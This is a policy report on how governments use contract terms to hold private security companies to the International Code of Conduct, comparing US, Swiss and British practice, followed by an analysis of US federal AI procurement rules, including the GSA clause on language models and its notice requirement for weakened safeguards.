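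The 12 per cent figure shows that officials who relied on certificates had not made a fairly simple comparison between two sets of records. It does not mean that 12 per cent of guards worked for companies in breach, because a contractor can comply without a certificate, the list may have been incomplete, and the job title misses many guards.

Outsiders also had trouble reporting problems to the Department. The director of a certification body that had certified more than 40 security companies told GAO that the body had nobody at the Department to tell if an incident put a contractor's certificate at risk. A former senior official traced the problem to a 2018 reorganisation, which left two full-time posts to do roughly the same work that about 30 had done before.

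The Department had also paid for PSC.3, a graded checklist that would let a contract manager judge a company's progress towards meeting PSC.1. The checklist could have helped officials with no training in auditing. By the time of GAO's audit, the Department had stopped paying to update it because the companies weren't using it.

Contracting officers' representatives do the day-to-day checks by watching the contractor's work on site. In 2015 Army auditors reported that one representative in Afghanistan might oversee up to five contracts with as many as 263 armed people, on top of unrelated duties. Army contracting officials told GAO that relying on these representatives was still not working. In *Hidden Costs*, a study for Transparency International mainly about corruption, Picard and Goodman (2022) write that "chronic undertraining and understaffing" in US agencies generally make it harder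 to hold security contractors to account.

The Department partly agreed with all three of GAO's recommendations. According to the web page that accompanies GAO's *Private Security Contractors* (2021), the Department made its head of logistics responsible for monitoring the whole system in October 2022. His office had earlier told the auditors that it did not see monitoring other parts of the Department as its job. The Department also planned a clearer definition of security work by September 2024, a working group by the end of that year and a new data field for guards by early 2025. The page lists these dates as estimates, so it does not show whether the Department met them.

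The Department also said it has no authority to monitor outside bodies. That would include the certification bodies, even though its officials treat their certificates as proof of compliance.

### What the Association found at one mine

The State Department and Switzerland leave much of the checking to the Association. Its review of a mine in Tanzania, unlike GAO's work, examined whether a company was following the Code, though the client was a mining company, Barrick, rather than a government.

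In April 2024, United Nations human rights experts sent a letter alleging violations at Barrick's North Mara mine. The letter mentioned the mine's security company, which ICoCA had certified. According to ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), a team visited in December 2024 and spoke to guards, mine managers, police, civil society groups and local residents.

The team found no credible evidence that the company had taken part in abuses. It also concluded that the company's work at the mine did not conflict with the principles of the Code or with human rights law.

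The team covered only the private guards and how they fitted into Barrick's security arrangements. It did not investigate the police, so its finding cannot clear the mine as a whole. The Association sent its detailed report and recommendations to the security company and Barrick, but its annual report contains only a summary. Barrick was also a non-voting observer of the Association, a status open to clients of security companies and others. The finding may still be correct, but outsiders cannot verify much of it.

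Even so, the review went further than a check of certificates, because the team visited the site and asked people outside the company what they had seen. A buyer who relied only on the company's good standing would have learned nothing during the eight months between the letter and the visit, since the company apparently remained certified throughout.

### Nine complaints and no expulsions

For 2025, ICoCA reports nine complaints, seven "active compliance concerns" and no terminations of membership. It turned away nine other complaints because they were about organisations other than security companies. These figures don't match ICoCA's other count for the year, perhaps because the two counts cover different periods or use different definitions of a complaint.

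The summary has no line for suspensions, so it is unclear whether the Association suspended anyone. It also does not name the companies behind the seven concerns, say what they were suspected of, or explain how the nine complaints ended. The Association's reporting has been uneven from year to year. ICoCA (2023) has a section on complaints, but ICoCA's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) does not. The Association now lists fuller public reporting on monitoring and complaints among its priorities.

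Companies do leave the Association, however. It had 157 companies at the end of October 2024, and 34 joined over the next year, but it then had 177 rather than 191, so 14 must have left. The same calculation shows no departures the year before, when 30 new companies brought the total from 127 to 157.

If the Association terminated nobody, the 14 companies left in some other way. Some may have closed, merged or decided that membership wasn't worth the fees. A company could also resign because the Association had started to question its conduct, and that would not count as a termination. A buyer would want to know why each company left, and one published line per company would be enough.

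The Association's accounts suggest two reasons why it might be slow to punish. The weaker is probably that it depends partly on the firms it oversees, whose fees brought in about 682,000 francs in 2024, or 39 per cent of its income. One company's fee is a small part of the total, and a reputation for tolerating abuse could cost the Association far more.

The second reason is that the Association can't afford many visits like the one to North Mara. It ran a deficit of about 266,000 francs in 2024, which cut its reserve by more than half. It spent about 77,000 francs on travel that year, down from 134,000 in 2023, and by late 2025 its companies were working in 106 countries and other territories.

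The US government's contribution fell from about 201,000 francs in 2023 to 108,000 in 2024. For 2025, the Association lists the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as its public funders, but not the United States. WPS contractors still pay their own fees, but the State Department seems to be relying on a monitor that it no longer helps fund.

Buyers have one way of hearing about problems early, through the board's compliance committee, which handles certification, monitoring and complaints. In 2025, two of its six members were the American and British government representatives. The Association's confidentiality rules make it unclear whether these representatives can pass what they learn to the officials who manage guard contracts.

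### The penalties governments have used

The most severe penalty an American agency can impose is suspension or debarment, which bars a company from new federal contracts. Army and Air Force contracting officials told GAO they could not recall this happening to any security company. The Air Force officials' answer is weak evidence because the Air Force generally uses its own personnel as guards, but the Army manages most of the Department's security contracts. GAO also compared the government's list of excluded firms with the companies the Department appeared to have hired for security since 2009. It found one match but could not tell whether that was a security company.

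Torres lost its place in WPS in 2016. The State Department penalised it mostly for poor management and invoicing on earlier contracts, and the evaluators were not applying the Code.

American authorities have also pursued security contractors for suspected fraud and overcharging. According to Picard and Goodman, DynCorp paid $1.5 million in 2020 to settle fraud allegations that its officials had taken kickbacks from subcontractors on police training in Iraq. They also cite a government audit of another security contractor, TigerSwan, which appears to have significantly overcharged the State Department in Afghanistan.

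In these cases, as with the British embassy's fixed deductions in Luanda for late or sleeping guards, the government was the one that lost out, and it had invoices, accounts or a duty log to prove it. A villager beaten by a guard usually has no such record, and the government has lost nothing it can put a figure on. A handful of cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest governments find it easier to punish a contractor for cheating them than for hurting somebody else.

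The Swiss embassy in South America that kept its guards after their employer refused to join the Association shows why it can be hard for a buyer to penalize a company. The embassy knew about the broken promise, but if it had ended the contract at once, it would have had to find another company willing to join or go without guards in a place that Switzerland itself classed as dangerous. The embassy would have faced these problems immediately, while the benefit of showing other companies that Switzerland meant what it said would have gone mostly to other embassies later.

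Australia could face the same problem. *Putting Private Security Regulation into Practice* (Boddi, Burdzy and Van Amstel, 2016) reports that its foreign ministry required bidders for guard work in certain places abroad to have signed the Code or to promise to sign it. Accepting a promise lets a good company start work before the paperwork is complete, but a company that breaks its promise will already have guards on site.

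None of these is a case of a government refusing or ending a contract because a company broke the Code. Switzerland's 2017 bans under its licensing rule also had other grounds. The British contracts and tenders set out what the Foreign Office may do to a contractor, but they would not normally record whether it has done so.

A government could have ended a contract for this reason without leaving a public trace, because officials can let a contract expire or, under terms like those in Britain's Somalia contract, end it without giving a reason. Boddi and colleagues noted in 2016 that there had been little discussion of how governments used their purchasing power to promote human rights standards in private security, and that nobody had yet documented good practice.

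### How to read an empty record

Suppose Tarn Guarding, the invented firm, wins a Defense Department convoy contract and reports no shootings for a year. The file would look the same in three different cases. The guards may have held their fire because they knew the company could lose the work. They may have fired and not reported it. Or they may have fired and told the official in charge, who took no action because the next convoy had to leave in the morning.

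Some fairly cheap checks would help distinguish between these possibilities. If each guard started the month with 120 rounds and some have fewer at the end, somebody has fired or lost ammunition. An inspector could also compare Tarn's reports with hospital records and press reports, or ask people who live along the road. If these sources revealed shootings that Tarn had not reported, the clean record would be due to poor detection.

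If the checks revealed nothing, Tarn's guards were probably careful, but they might have been just as careful without the contract. To find out, a researcher would have to compare similar jobs with and without the clause, or the same company before and after it signed. GAO's small sample shows that the Defense Department has had contracts with and without the clause. The researcher would need incident data from an outside source for both groups, because guards with no contractual duty to report a shooting will report fewer.

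An auditor could use the buyer's own files to check whether officials are unwilling to punish companies. The auditor would list every serious breach that officials knew about and record whether they gave a warning, withheld money, had the guard removed or renewed the contract without doing any of these. Many such renewals after serious breaches would be hard to explain except as unwillingness to punish. The Association could publish a similar list for its seven compliance concerns without naming the companies.

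On the evidence available, poor detection best explains the Defense Department's record, at least up to 2021. Officials who can't list their guard contracts are unlikely to notice most breaches of them. The number of complaints to the Association also looks low for 177 companies in so many countries, and many people with a grievance have probably never heard of the Association. The Swiss embassy's case instead suggests a reluctance to punish.

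The case for deterrence is weaker, but it has some support. The Association's secretariat and the Swiss foreign ministry both say that companies joined because buyers demanded it, so companies do respond to the prospect of losing a bid. It is less certain that they worry about losing a contract they already hold, and what has happened to other contractors gives them little reason to.

### Four buyers compared

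Switzerland has the most consistent written rule, because one law binds all its federal authorities. Britain relies most on the wording of each contract, and the two American departments fall in between.

The four are more alike after the contract is signed. Each is clearer about what a company must promise or prove at the start than about what will happen if it misbehaves two years into the job.

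| | State Department | Defense Department | Switzerland | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | WPS, for diplomats in high-threat places | Guard work in designated areas of military operations abroad; some commands add the clause elsewhere | Federal guard contracts in complex environments abroad | Contracts that include the Code, such as those for Iraq and Somalia |
| Proof before award | Under WPS III, a letter from the Association within 60 days after award and before any work starts | None specified; contracting officers may ask for a certificate | Membership of the Association | For Iraq in 2012/13, written answers about signing and complying; no published general rule |
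| Checks during the contract | The Association's monitoring; performance reviews that count in later bids | Contracting officers' representatives, often overstretched; incident reports from the company | The Association's monitoring; the company must report any use of force or loss of membership | Managers on site and visiting advisers in Iraq; a weekly review in Luanda |
| Penalties used | Torres lost its WPS place in 2016 over poor past work, not over the Code | Army and Air Force officials recalled no suspension or debarment | One company that refused to join kept its embassy contract for the time being | Not known; the contracts allow deductions, removal of guards and termination |

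## When a buyer has power over a security company

A security company has a commercial reason to follow the Code if it expects a breach to cost more than compliance. Governments that put the Code into contracts assume their business is valuable enough to give companies this reason. Elke Krahmann, a professor of security studies at Brunel University, doubts this, and the scarcity of penalties somewhat supports her view.

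### Choice, voice and exit

In *Choice, voice, and exit*, Krahmann (2016) asks why security companies would regulate themselves. They may hope that customers will prefer them for it, or they may want to head off a stricter law, a motive political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy". Krahmann thinks this second motive was weak in the United States because the Bush and Obama administrations both favoured voluntary standards over federal licences. Most of the pressure therefore had to come from customers.

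She adapts a theory from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Choice means picking a better company at the start. Voice means telling a company what the customer wants, through contract terms, monitoring and complaints. Exit means ending the contract or barring the company from later contracts. Exit is less precise than voice, because a company that loses a customer may not know why, but voice takes staff and expertise.

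The US government had less choice than the size of the industry suggests. Between 2003 and 2008, 310 companies had contracts or subcontracts to guard American agencies and their contractors in Iraq, but ten companies received 75 per cent of the money. Large open-ended contracts favour big, established firms that can send many guards at short notice. Mergers narrow the field further. In 2014 the holding company Constellis brought together Triple Canopy, International Development Solutions and the former Blackwater. The first two had been separate companies among the eight that won WPS contracts in 2010.

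American agencies relied mainly on voice, meaning they made demands of the companies, but they often lacked the staff to enforce those demands. In one survey, almost 40 per cent of the officials overseeing guard contracts in Iraq said their training had not prepared them, and a quarter said they had too little time. Krahmann wrongly describes one demand, the House's plan for compulsory certificates, as if it had become law.

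Buyers rarely dropped a security company, even when the warning signs were strong. Between January 2005 and September 2007, Blackwater guards in Iraq escalated force in at least 195 incidents. They fired first in 84 per cent of them, although their contract allowed only defensive force. DynCorp had 102 shooting incidents and fired first in 62 per cent, while Triple Canopy had 36 and fired first in 83 per cent. These counts aren't a sound basis for ranking the companies, because they aren't adjusted for how many journeys each one guarded. All three companies later won more government work.

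Krahmann's reasons are that agencies did not share information well, companies changed their names, and some jobs had no other supplier. Officials were also loyal to American firms they knew. These officials preferred to have individual guards dismissed, which does a company little harm because it can hire replacements. Krahmann concludes that self-regulation is unlikely to be an adequate substitute for a global licensing system.

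Most of her evidence comes from before the Association opened, and it concerns one government. She plausibly argues that other public buyers face the same obstacles, but she does not test whether private clients are better at punishing companies.

### Several buyers with one demand

Deborah Avant, a political scientist at the University of Denver, is more hopeful. *Can Networks Govern?* (Sabaratnam, Patomäki and colleagues, 2017) collects four responses to her 2016 article on how the rules for private security emerged, along with her reply.

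Avant asks how deadlocked governments, companies and campaigners came to agree. American officials had refused to consider an international code. Switzerland brought them into talks by proposing only to catalogue existing law, which committed them to nothing new. During the talks, which led to the Montreux Document and then to the Code, the Americans changed their minds about what they wanted. Defense Department officials tracking incidents in Iraq had seen that US government contracts covered only a small part of the private guarding there, and a shared standard could also cover guards who worked for other clients. American support made the Code more attractive to companies and campaigners.

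Avant's critics think her account is too favourable to the result. Kavi Abraham argues that the United States made a political choice when it rejected UN-led talks and joined a forum that favoured voluntary rules. Heikki Patomäki sees the Code as a copy of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme that companies join partly to improve their brands. Anna Leander objects that Avant treats the Montreux Document as a solution when it is one of many competing sets of rules, and that the rules themselves help the industry expand.

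Avant replies that she never claimed to have found a "true" solution. She uses "effective governance" to mean that people with different interests respond to a problem together in ways that seem to work. She also thought it was too early to say much about how far the process had changed the companies.

That is a modest standard, and the Code could meet it without any guard behaving better. But Avant's account matters for Krahmann's argument because it suggests that customers could discipline a company together even if each is too weak or too dependent to do so alone. If several customers all require membership of the Association, a company that loses its membership would lose all of them at once.

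### When keeping the Code pays

A simple condition shows how these arguments fit together. For a company that cares only about money, keeping the Code pays when

p × s × V > c

Here p is the chance that somebody finds a breach, s is the chance that the company loses its contract if somebody finds one, V is the profit it would then lose, and c is the cost of compliance over the same period.

Suppose Tarn Guarding, the invented firm, expects $20 million in profit from a contract, and proper vetting, training and supervision would cost it $1 million. If the buyer finds one breach in ten and ends the contract over one in five of those it finds, Tarn's expected loss from a breach is 0.1 × 0.2 × $20 million, or $0.4 million, so it would save money by ignoring the Code. If the buyer instead ended the contract over four in five of the breaches it found, the expected loss would rise to $1.6 million,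 and complying would cost Tarn less than ignoring the Code.

The break-even point for s in this example is 0.5. A buyer unwilling to end contracts more often would have to find over a quarter of all breaches instead. Since the terms multiply, a buyer that never finds breaches or never acts on them has no power, however large the contract. Overworked monitors keep p low, and a shortage of alternative companies keeps s low. The two may also be linked, because an official who depends on a contractor has little reason to look hard for breaches.

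A buyer with great power to make companies join the Association could have very little power over how their guards behave, because a membership rule is far easier to enforce than a rule on conduct. The buyer can look a company up on the Association's list, so p is close to 1, and if it rejects every non-member, s is also close to 1. If Tarn had a one-in-four chance of winning the $20 million contract, staying outside the Association would cost it $5 million in expected profit. Joining would be worthwhile even if fees and audits came to $1 million.

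The condition also assumes that a careless company always breaks the Code and a careful one never does, whereas training only makes a breach less likely. If training cuts the chance of a serious breach from 30 to 10 per cent, then even with s at 0.8 it saves Tarn only a fifth of $1.6 million, or $0.32 million, which is less than it costs. A buyer would do better to penalise missing training records and unreported incidents as well, because it can find these before a serious breach happens.

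Reputation and other clients can strengthen the buyer's threat. If Tarn earned another $40 million from customers who would also drop it, the original threat, with s at 0.2, would be worth $1.2 million. This works only if those customers hear about the breach and care about it, and a company can weaken the effect by changing its name. The condition also leaves out fines, lawsuits and prosecutions. It doesn't account for managers who would follow the Code at a loss because they think it is right, or ignore it because their bonus depends on this year's profit.

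### How much business is at stake

WPS had funding of $2.3 billion in fiscal 2013, according to Boddi and colleagues. V is profit, which is only part of that spending. With an invented profit margin of 5 per cent, companies would have earned about $115 million from the programme that year. An equal split among the eight companies then in the pool would give each roughly $14 million, though the real shares were very unequal.

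A contract of the same value also matters more to some companies than to others. DynCorp reported in 2009 that 95 per cent of its revenue came from the State and Defense Departments, while Krahmann notes that some international firms claimed to earn up to 80 per cent of theirs from private clients. Washington could have ruined DynCorp by dropping it, but a firm with mostly private clients could have survived losing its government work.

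The United Nations is another large customer. In 2010 more than 5,000 commercial guards supported its agencies in the field, and its guidelines on armed security companies refer to the Montreux Document. ICoCA's *Factsheet for Private Security Companies* lists the United Nations, FIFA, GE, Maersk and Philip Morris International among the buyers that require or prefer affiliation, membership or certification. But the factsheet is meant to recruit members, and "required or preferred" could mean anything from an eligibility condition to a suggestion.

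The evidence of private demand is better for particular places. ICoCA's *Case for Support*, a fundraising paper from shortly before the Association's tenth anniversary in 2023, reports that more and more clients in markets such as Iraq require membership. ICoCA's *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that every security company working on the East African Crude Oil Pipeline must be a member.

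Elsewhere the demand is much weaker. Even according to the fundraising paper, clients choose companies "based primarily on cost". According to ICoCA's *Enhancing Security Standards in Egypt* (2026), the president of a member company in Egypt complained in 2025 that few people there knew of the Association, even at foreign embassies and at multinationals with observer status. Observer status doesn't oblige a client to hire members. In April 2026 the secretariat suggested asking applicants for that status for firmer evidence of commitment, such as a reference to the Association in their procurement documents.

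### Two or three bidders

A buyer can exclude companies that fall short only if enough others want the work. Three notices from the British Foreign Office suggest that buyers often can't count on this: *Security Services for British Embassy Manama* (FCDO, 2022), the overseas missions award (FCDO, 2024), and *Provision of Security Guarding Services to the British Embassy in Rome* (FCDO, 2026).

| Contract | Bids | Value | Winner |
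|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy in Manama, 2022 | 2 | £1.14 million | G4S |
| Overseas missions, 2024 | 2 | £13.98 million, including extensions | Minimal Risk |
| Embassy in Rome, 2026 | 3 | £4.13 million | ICTS Italia |

The Foreign Office had two bidders for Manama. If it had required membership in the Association and one of them had not been a member, only one offer would have been left. The notices don't name the losing bidders, so it is unclear whether a membership rule would have excluded anyone.

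Manama is the most informative case because any company could bid. The Foreign Office limited the overseas missions contract to a restricted procedure, which lets a buyer decide who may bid, so more than two companies may have been interested. Rome is less relevant to the Code because the contract there is for unarmed guards in a stable capital.

Two bidders can still compete hard on price. G4S won the Manama contract with a price 40 per cent below the Foreign Office's original estimate. Price was the only award criterion in the notice, so a bidder could not have earned points for spending more on training. The Confederation of European Security Services, a trade body, claimed in 1999 that public authorities chose guards on price alone in 85 to 100 per cent of cases. It had an interest in persuading them to pay more. The overseas missions contract is a counterexample, because technical quality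 counted for 70 per cent of the marks.

Some of the same companies also reappear in the British market over time. Britain spent £454 million on private security worldwide between 2002 and 2012, and most of the contracts went to ArmorGroup (which G4S bought in 2008), Control Risks and Minimal Risk. A decade later, G4S and Minimal Risk won two of the three contracts in the table. This suggests that the Foreign Office would have few experienced replacements if either company behaved badly, though it doesn't mean that either did.

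Long contracts can both strengthen and weaken a buyer's power. The overseas missions and Rome contracts can each run for five years with extensions. A company that lost one might have to wait years for another chance, which raises V. But an official who ended the contract after two years would need a replacement quickly, perhaps from the one or two losing bidders, which lowers s. A buyer can more easily be strict before the award, especially if it announces a membership rule early enough for more companies to join.

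### Did contracts raise membership?

The number of companies in the Association rose by about 18 per cent a year on average between October 2023 and October 2025, though growth was slower in the second year. ICoCA's *Q2 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a total of 170 partway through that second year, and by April 2026 it was 189.

Affiliates, which don't need a certificate, account for some of this growth, but not most of the recent growth. Of the 34 companies that joined in the year to October 2025, 11 joined as certified members and 11 as transitional members.

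The distribution of ICoCA members across countries is consistent with buyers driving membership. Iraq, where clients increasingly require membership, has more member companies than any other country, and most of the larger security companies there now belong, according to ICoCA. The WPS rule can explain only part of this, because it would affect an Iraqi firm mainly as a subcontractor. Private clients probably account for more of the recent growth outside the United States than the rule does.

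Companies also seem to stop at the level their customers ask for. The secretariat told the board in April 2026 that some affiliates don't move up because they lack the capacity or because the market doesn't demand it. In Uganda, by contrast, the prospect of mandatory certification can push companies to move up. If they expect a regulator to impose it, this is an example of Krahmann's shadow of hierarchy, and buyers are only partly responsible for the progress.

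Clients may also require membership because many companies have already joined. The fundraising paper describes Iraq as a market where the Association had already reached a "critical mass" of members, and a client can safely demand membership once many good companies have it. The State Department reasoned similarly in 2013, when it made its plan depend on enough companies joining. Once early members have made a requirement practical, it brings in the companies that held back.

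Contract rules very probably raised membership, but nobody can say by how much because there are no figures for how many companies would have joined without them.

### Did guards behave better?

The best numbers on conduct come from Iraq, but they predate the Code. After the Nisour Square killings, the US government set up a database of serious incidents involving security companies and investigated more of these incidents. Over the next two years, reports of small-arms fire and escalating force fell. Krahmann points out that the companies themselves had to report the incidents, so the fall may partly reflect underreporting. Iraq was also becoming less violent, which would have given guards fewer reasons to shoot. If the improvement was real, it is evidence for closer monitoring (a higher p), not for the Code.

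There is less evidence from the years since the Association was founded. ICoCA says that the membership requirement on the East African pipeline is "driving up security standards on the project", and it took a film crew to Uganda in 2026 to document this. The minutes contain no figures for complaints or uses of force before and after the requirement. The pipeline would be a good place to collect these figures, because one rule covers every security company on the project.

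The secretariat also reports that it rarely finds significant problems when it recertifies companies. This could mean that monitoring keeps standards up, or that companies with serious problems left before their certificates came up for renewal. The secretariat is also judging its own oversight.

Training and vetting have probably improved somewhat. A company that needs a certificate to win work has to show an auditor its procedures, and some companies must have written or tightened theirs for that purpose. It is much less certain that their guards used force less often as a result, because buyers have penalized companies far more for lacking a certificate than for employing a guard who shoots without good reason.

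## What governments now require in AI contracts

Binding White House memoranda govern how US federal agencies buy AI models. Since 19 October 2026, a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, has also applied. These terms mostly protect the government's data and money. Some protect people affected by official decisions, and others are meant to keep models politically neutral. A vendor must also report when its safeguards get weaker, but none of the reported terms requires a vendor to keep its public safety commitments.

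### What the White House asks of agencies

On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued two memoranda signed by its director, Russell Vought. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers how agencies use AI. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers how they buy it. Like the Code, the memoranda bind a vendor only if an agency writes their requirements into a contract.

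The memorandum on use is strictest about "high-impact" AI, which broadly means systems that can seriously affect someone's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review, agencies' main duties are to train staff, make it possible for a human to intervene, offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions, and stop or pause any high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements. They must also publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year. An agency can waive some requirements for high-impact AI but must report the waiver publicly and justify it.

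These rules could help someone a good deal if a model wrongly marks their benefit claim as fraudulent, but they do very little for someone harmed in an attack that a stranger planned with the same model. Even if the agency stopped using the model, the developer could keep selling it to everyone else.

The memorandum on buying AI is mainly about getting good value. *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, summarises the memorandum's aims as efficiency, competition, low cost and avoiding dependence on one vendor. Agencies must also manage risks to privacy and civil rights and monitor a system's performance after purchase, according to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Neither summary lists a requirement about dangerous capabilities.

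### Political neutrality

The government has gone further on political bias. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A third OMB memorandum, M-26-04, explains how agencies should apply them (Vought, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025).

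Vendors seeking federal contracts must measure political bias in their models and disclose it, as the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. OMB's guidance does not cover models that a contractor uses only incidentally for its own administration. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director acts before then, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

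In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and barely scrutinises existing contracts. The State Department's guard contracts have a similar weakness, because the department accepts a company's own written confirmation that it meets PSC.1. A vendor that tests its own model can choose questions on which the model does well, and an agency would have to run its own tests to detect this.

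Still, the neutrality order shows that the federal government is willing to use its purchasing power to change how a model behaves, as well as how a vendor handles data. The government chose the behaviour it wanted, told agencies to make it part of their purchasing and asked vendors for evidence. It could use the same method to ask for test results on whether a model helps people build weapons.

### Three versions of one clause

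GSA began with a very broad proposal. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contracting officers to insert its clause in all solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026), vendors would have had to disclose their training methods and their systems' limitations, and to grant an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful government purpose. Such a licence would leave vendors little room to limit how the government used their systems, the issue that also divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. The draft would also have banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities.

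The industry objected strongly. GSA published a second draft on 17 June in its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until 3 August. The new draft dropped the ban on foreign components. It also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and capped what a vendor might owe for removing its system, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

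After receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, GSA made further concessions and issued the final text on 28 September. The June draft had required models to be "truthful" and "neutral, nonpartisan" tools free of "ideological dogmas", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The final clause requires vendors only to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when asked for facts or analysis. The neutrality memorandum still binds agencies, so an agency could ask a vendor for more than the clause requires.

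Nobody commented on the Defense Department's 2014 proposal to make PSC.1 binding on private security companies. AI vendors, however, contested both of GSA's drafts and won changes each time, which suggests they would also contest a safety clause if it cost them much.

The clause is a class deviation, like the Defense Department's recent changes to its own rules. It remains GSA policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation after another round of public comment. It applies to GSA tenders issued from 19 October 2026, and contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), reports that GSA planned an update, due on 6 November, to add the clause to its schedule contracts, which many agencies order from.

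Since 29 September 2026, federal agencies have been under orders to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications, so searches for these contract terms may need both phrases. Agencies don't have to reissue older contracts, and for now both terms cover the same systems, according to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*. The change should make little difference to GSA's clause, which defines its scope by large language models (LLMs).

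### What the clause covers

The clause applies only when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It normally doesn't cover a contractor that uses a chatbot only in its own back office. The Defense Department's clause on security guards is broader in this respect, because it also covers contractors that hire guards only to protect their own deliveries.

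Most of the duties concern data. A vendor can't use government data to improve its models unless the contract allows it, and it can't sell the data or use it for advertising. It must keep the data separate from other customers' data, and must usually store it either on agreed premises or in cloud services authorised by FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves their security. When the contract ends, the vendor must delete the data and anything it built for the government from that data, including the weights of fine-tuned models.

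Other terms make it easier for the government to change vendors. The vendor must let an agency export its data in open or standard formats and must not create serious barriers to switching services. The government wants this mainly to save money, but it can also threaten to leave more credibly than the Swiss embassy in South America could.

GSA also wants to limit foreign influence. Contractors must use American systems as far as they can, and they must disclose whether anyone has modified a model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. These rules protect the government from espionage and manipulation. The disclosure rule is also one of the few that require a vendor to tell the customer why somebody changed a model.

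To help officials oversee a system, the vendor must provide "commercially reasonable means" for people to trace what the system does and intervene in it. If the model works through intermediate steps, such as looking up documents or using other software, officials must be able to see a summary of the steps it recorded. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that the vendor doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning. These terms could help someone appealing a decision, because an official could check which records the system had used.

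### When safeguards get weaker

The clause's notice requirement comes closest to the vendors' safety commitments. The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days if a material change makes a model noticeably more biased or less accurate, or noticeably weakens its safeguards, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. These safeguards could include a filter that stops the model from answering questions about making weapons.

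The vendor must report the weakened safeguard but doesn't have to restore it. The reporting duty also sets no minimum level of safeguards, because it covers only changes from the model's earlier state. A vendor that loosens a strict filter against weapons questions must send a notice, but a competitor whose model never had such a filter has nothing to report.

The seven-day deadline for reporting a weakened safeguard is also odd, because it apparently runs from the change itself. Vendors must normally give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). An agency could therefore get a month's warning of a routine upgrade but learn of a weakened safeguard only after people had been using the model for a week.

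The government has stronger powers of its own. It may run automated tests of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and anything else it chooses. It may also suspend its use of the model "at any time". An agency that found the model helping with cyberattacks could therefore stop using it without proving that the vendor had broken a promise. In the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the vendor had satisfactorily dealt with the performance problem.

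The government has only given itself permission to test models, and the terms FedScoop quotes do not set a testing schedule or a passing score. A suspension also does not affect other customers.

Suppose a fictional developer, Hollin, has publicly promised that before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model could help someone with biological weapons. Hollin sells an agency a chatbot that answers questions about pensions. The next year, Hollin rushes out a new model without the test.

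Hollin would have to give the agency 30 days' notice of the new model. The reported terms wouldn't require Hollin to run the test or to admit skipping it. Hollin might not have to send the seven-day notice either, because skipping a test doesn't by itself weaken any safeguard in the model. The agency could run its own test, but officials who bought a chatbot for pensions would have little reason to ask it about pathogens.

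If Hollin also removed the model's filter against weapons questions, it would have to report the change. The agency could suspend the chatbot, and Hollin would lose some income. The public would be no safer, though, unless the loss led Hollin to restore the filter for everyone.

Hollin could even remove the filter only from the version it sells to the public. It would then probably have nothing to report, because the agency's version would not have changed.

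### Which outside standards the clause uses

The final clause cites the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI, but Mondaq and The Legal 500 describe the framework as a source of definitions. GSA uses its list of tasks, such as AI design and deployment, to decide which subcontractors the main contractor's duties also apply to. A vendor doesn't have to follow the framework's advice on managing risk to satisfy that part of the clause. The Defense Department, by contrast, required its private security contractors to comply with PSC.1.

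The clause also draws on a NIST security publication to define open-source components. FedRAMP matters more, because a vendor may need its authorisation to hold government data, but it concerns the security of a cloud service, and a secure service could still host a model that gives effective instructions for making a nerve agent.

None of the reported terms cites a developer's own safety commitments or requires compliance with an outside standard on dangerous capabilities. The clause overrides any contractor policy or terms of service that conflict with it, so a vendor's policies could lose force under the contract. A safety policy that doesn't conflict is unaffected, but the clause doesn't turn it into a promise to the government.

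### Who checks

Contractors can show that they comply through written statements from subcontractors, copies of the terms they passed on and records of their own checks. GSA also accepts existing FedRAMP, audit or certification material as evidence that a subcontractor can handle government data. So an independent auditor may have reviewed a vendor's data security, but the reported terms don't require an independent audit of how the model behaves.

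| Term | What it mainly protects | What the government relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on using, storing and keeping government data | The buyer's data | The vendor's word and records; security approvals for cloud services |
| Export of data in open formats | The buyer's money and its freedom to switch | Product features that the agency can try out |
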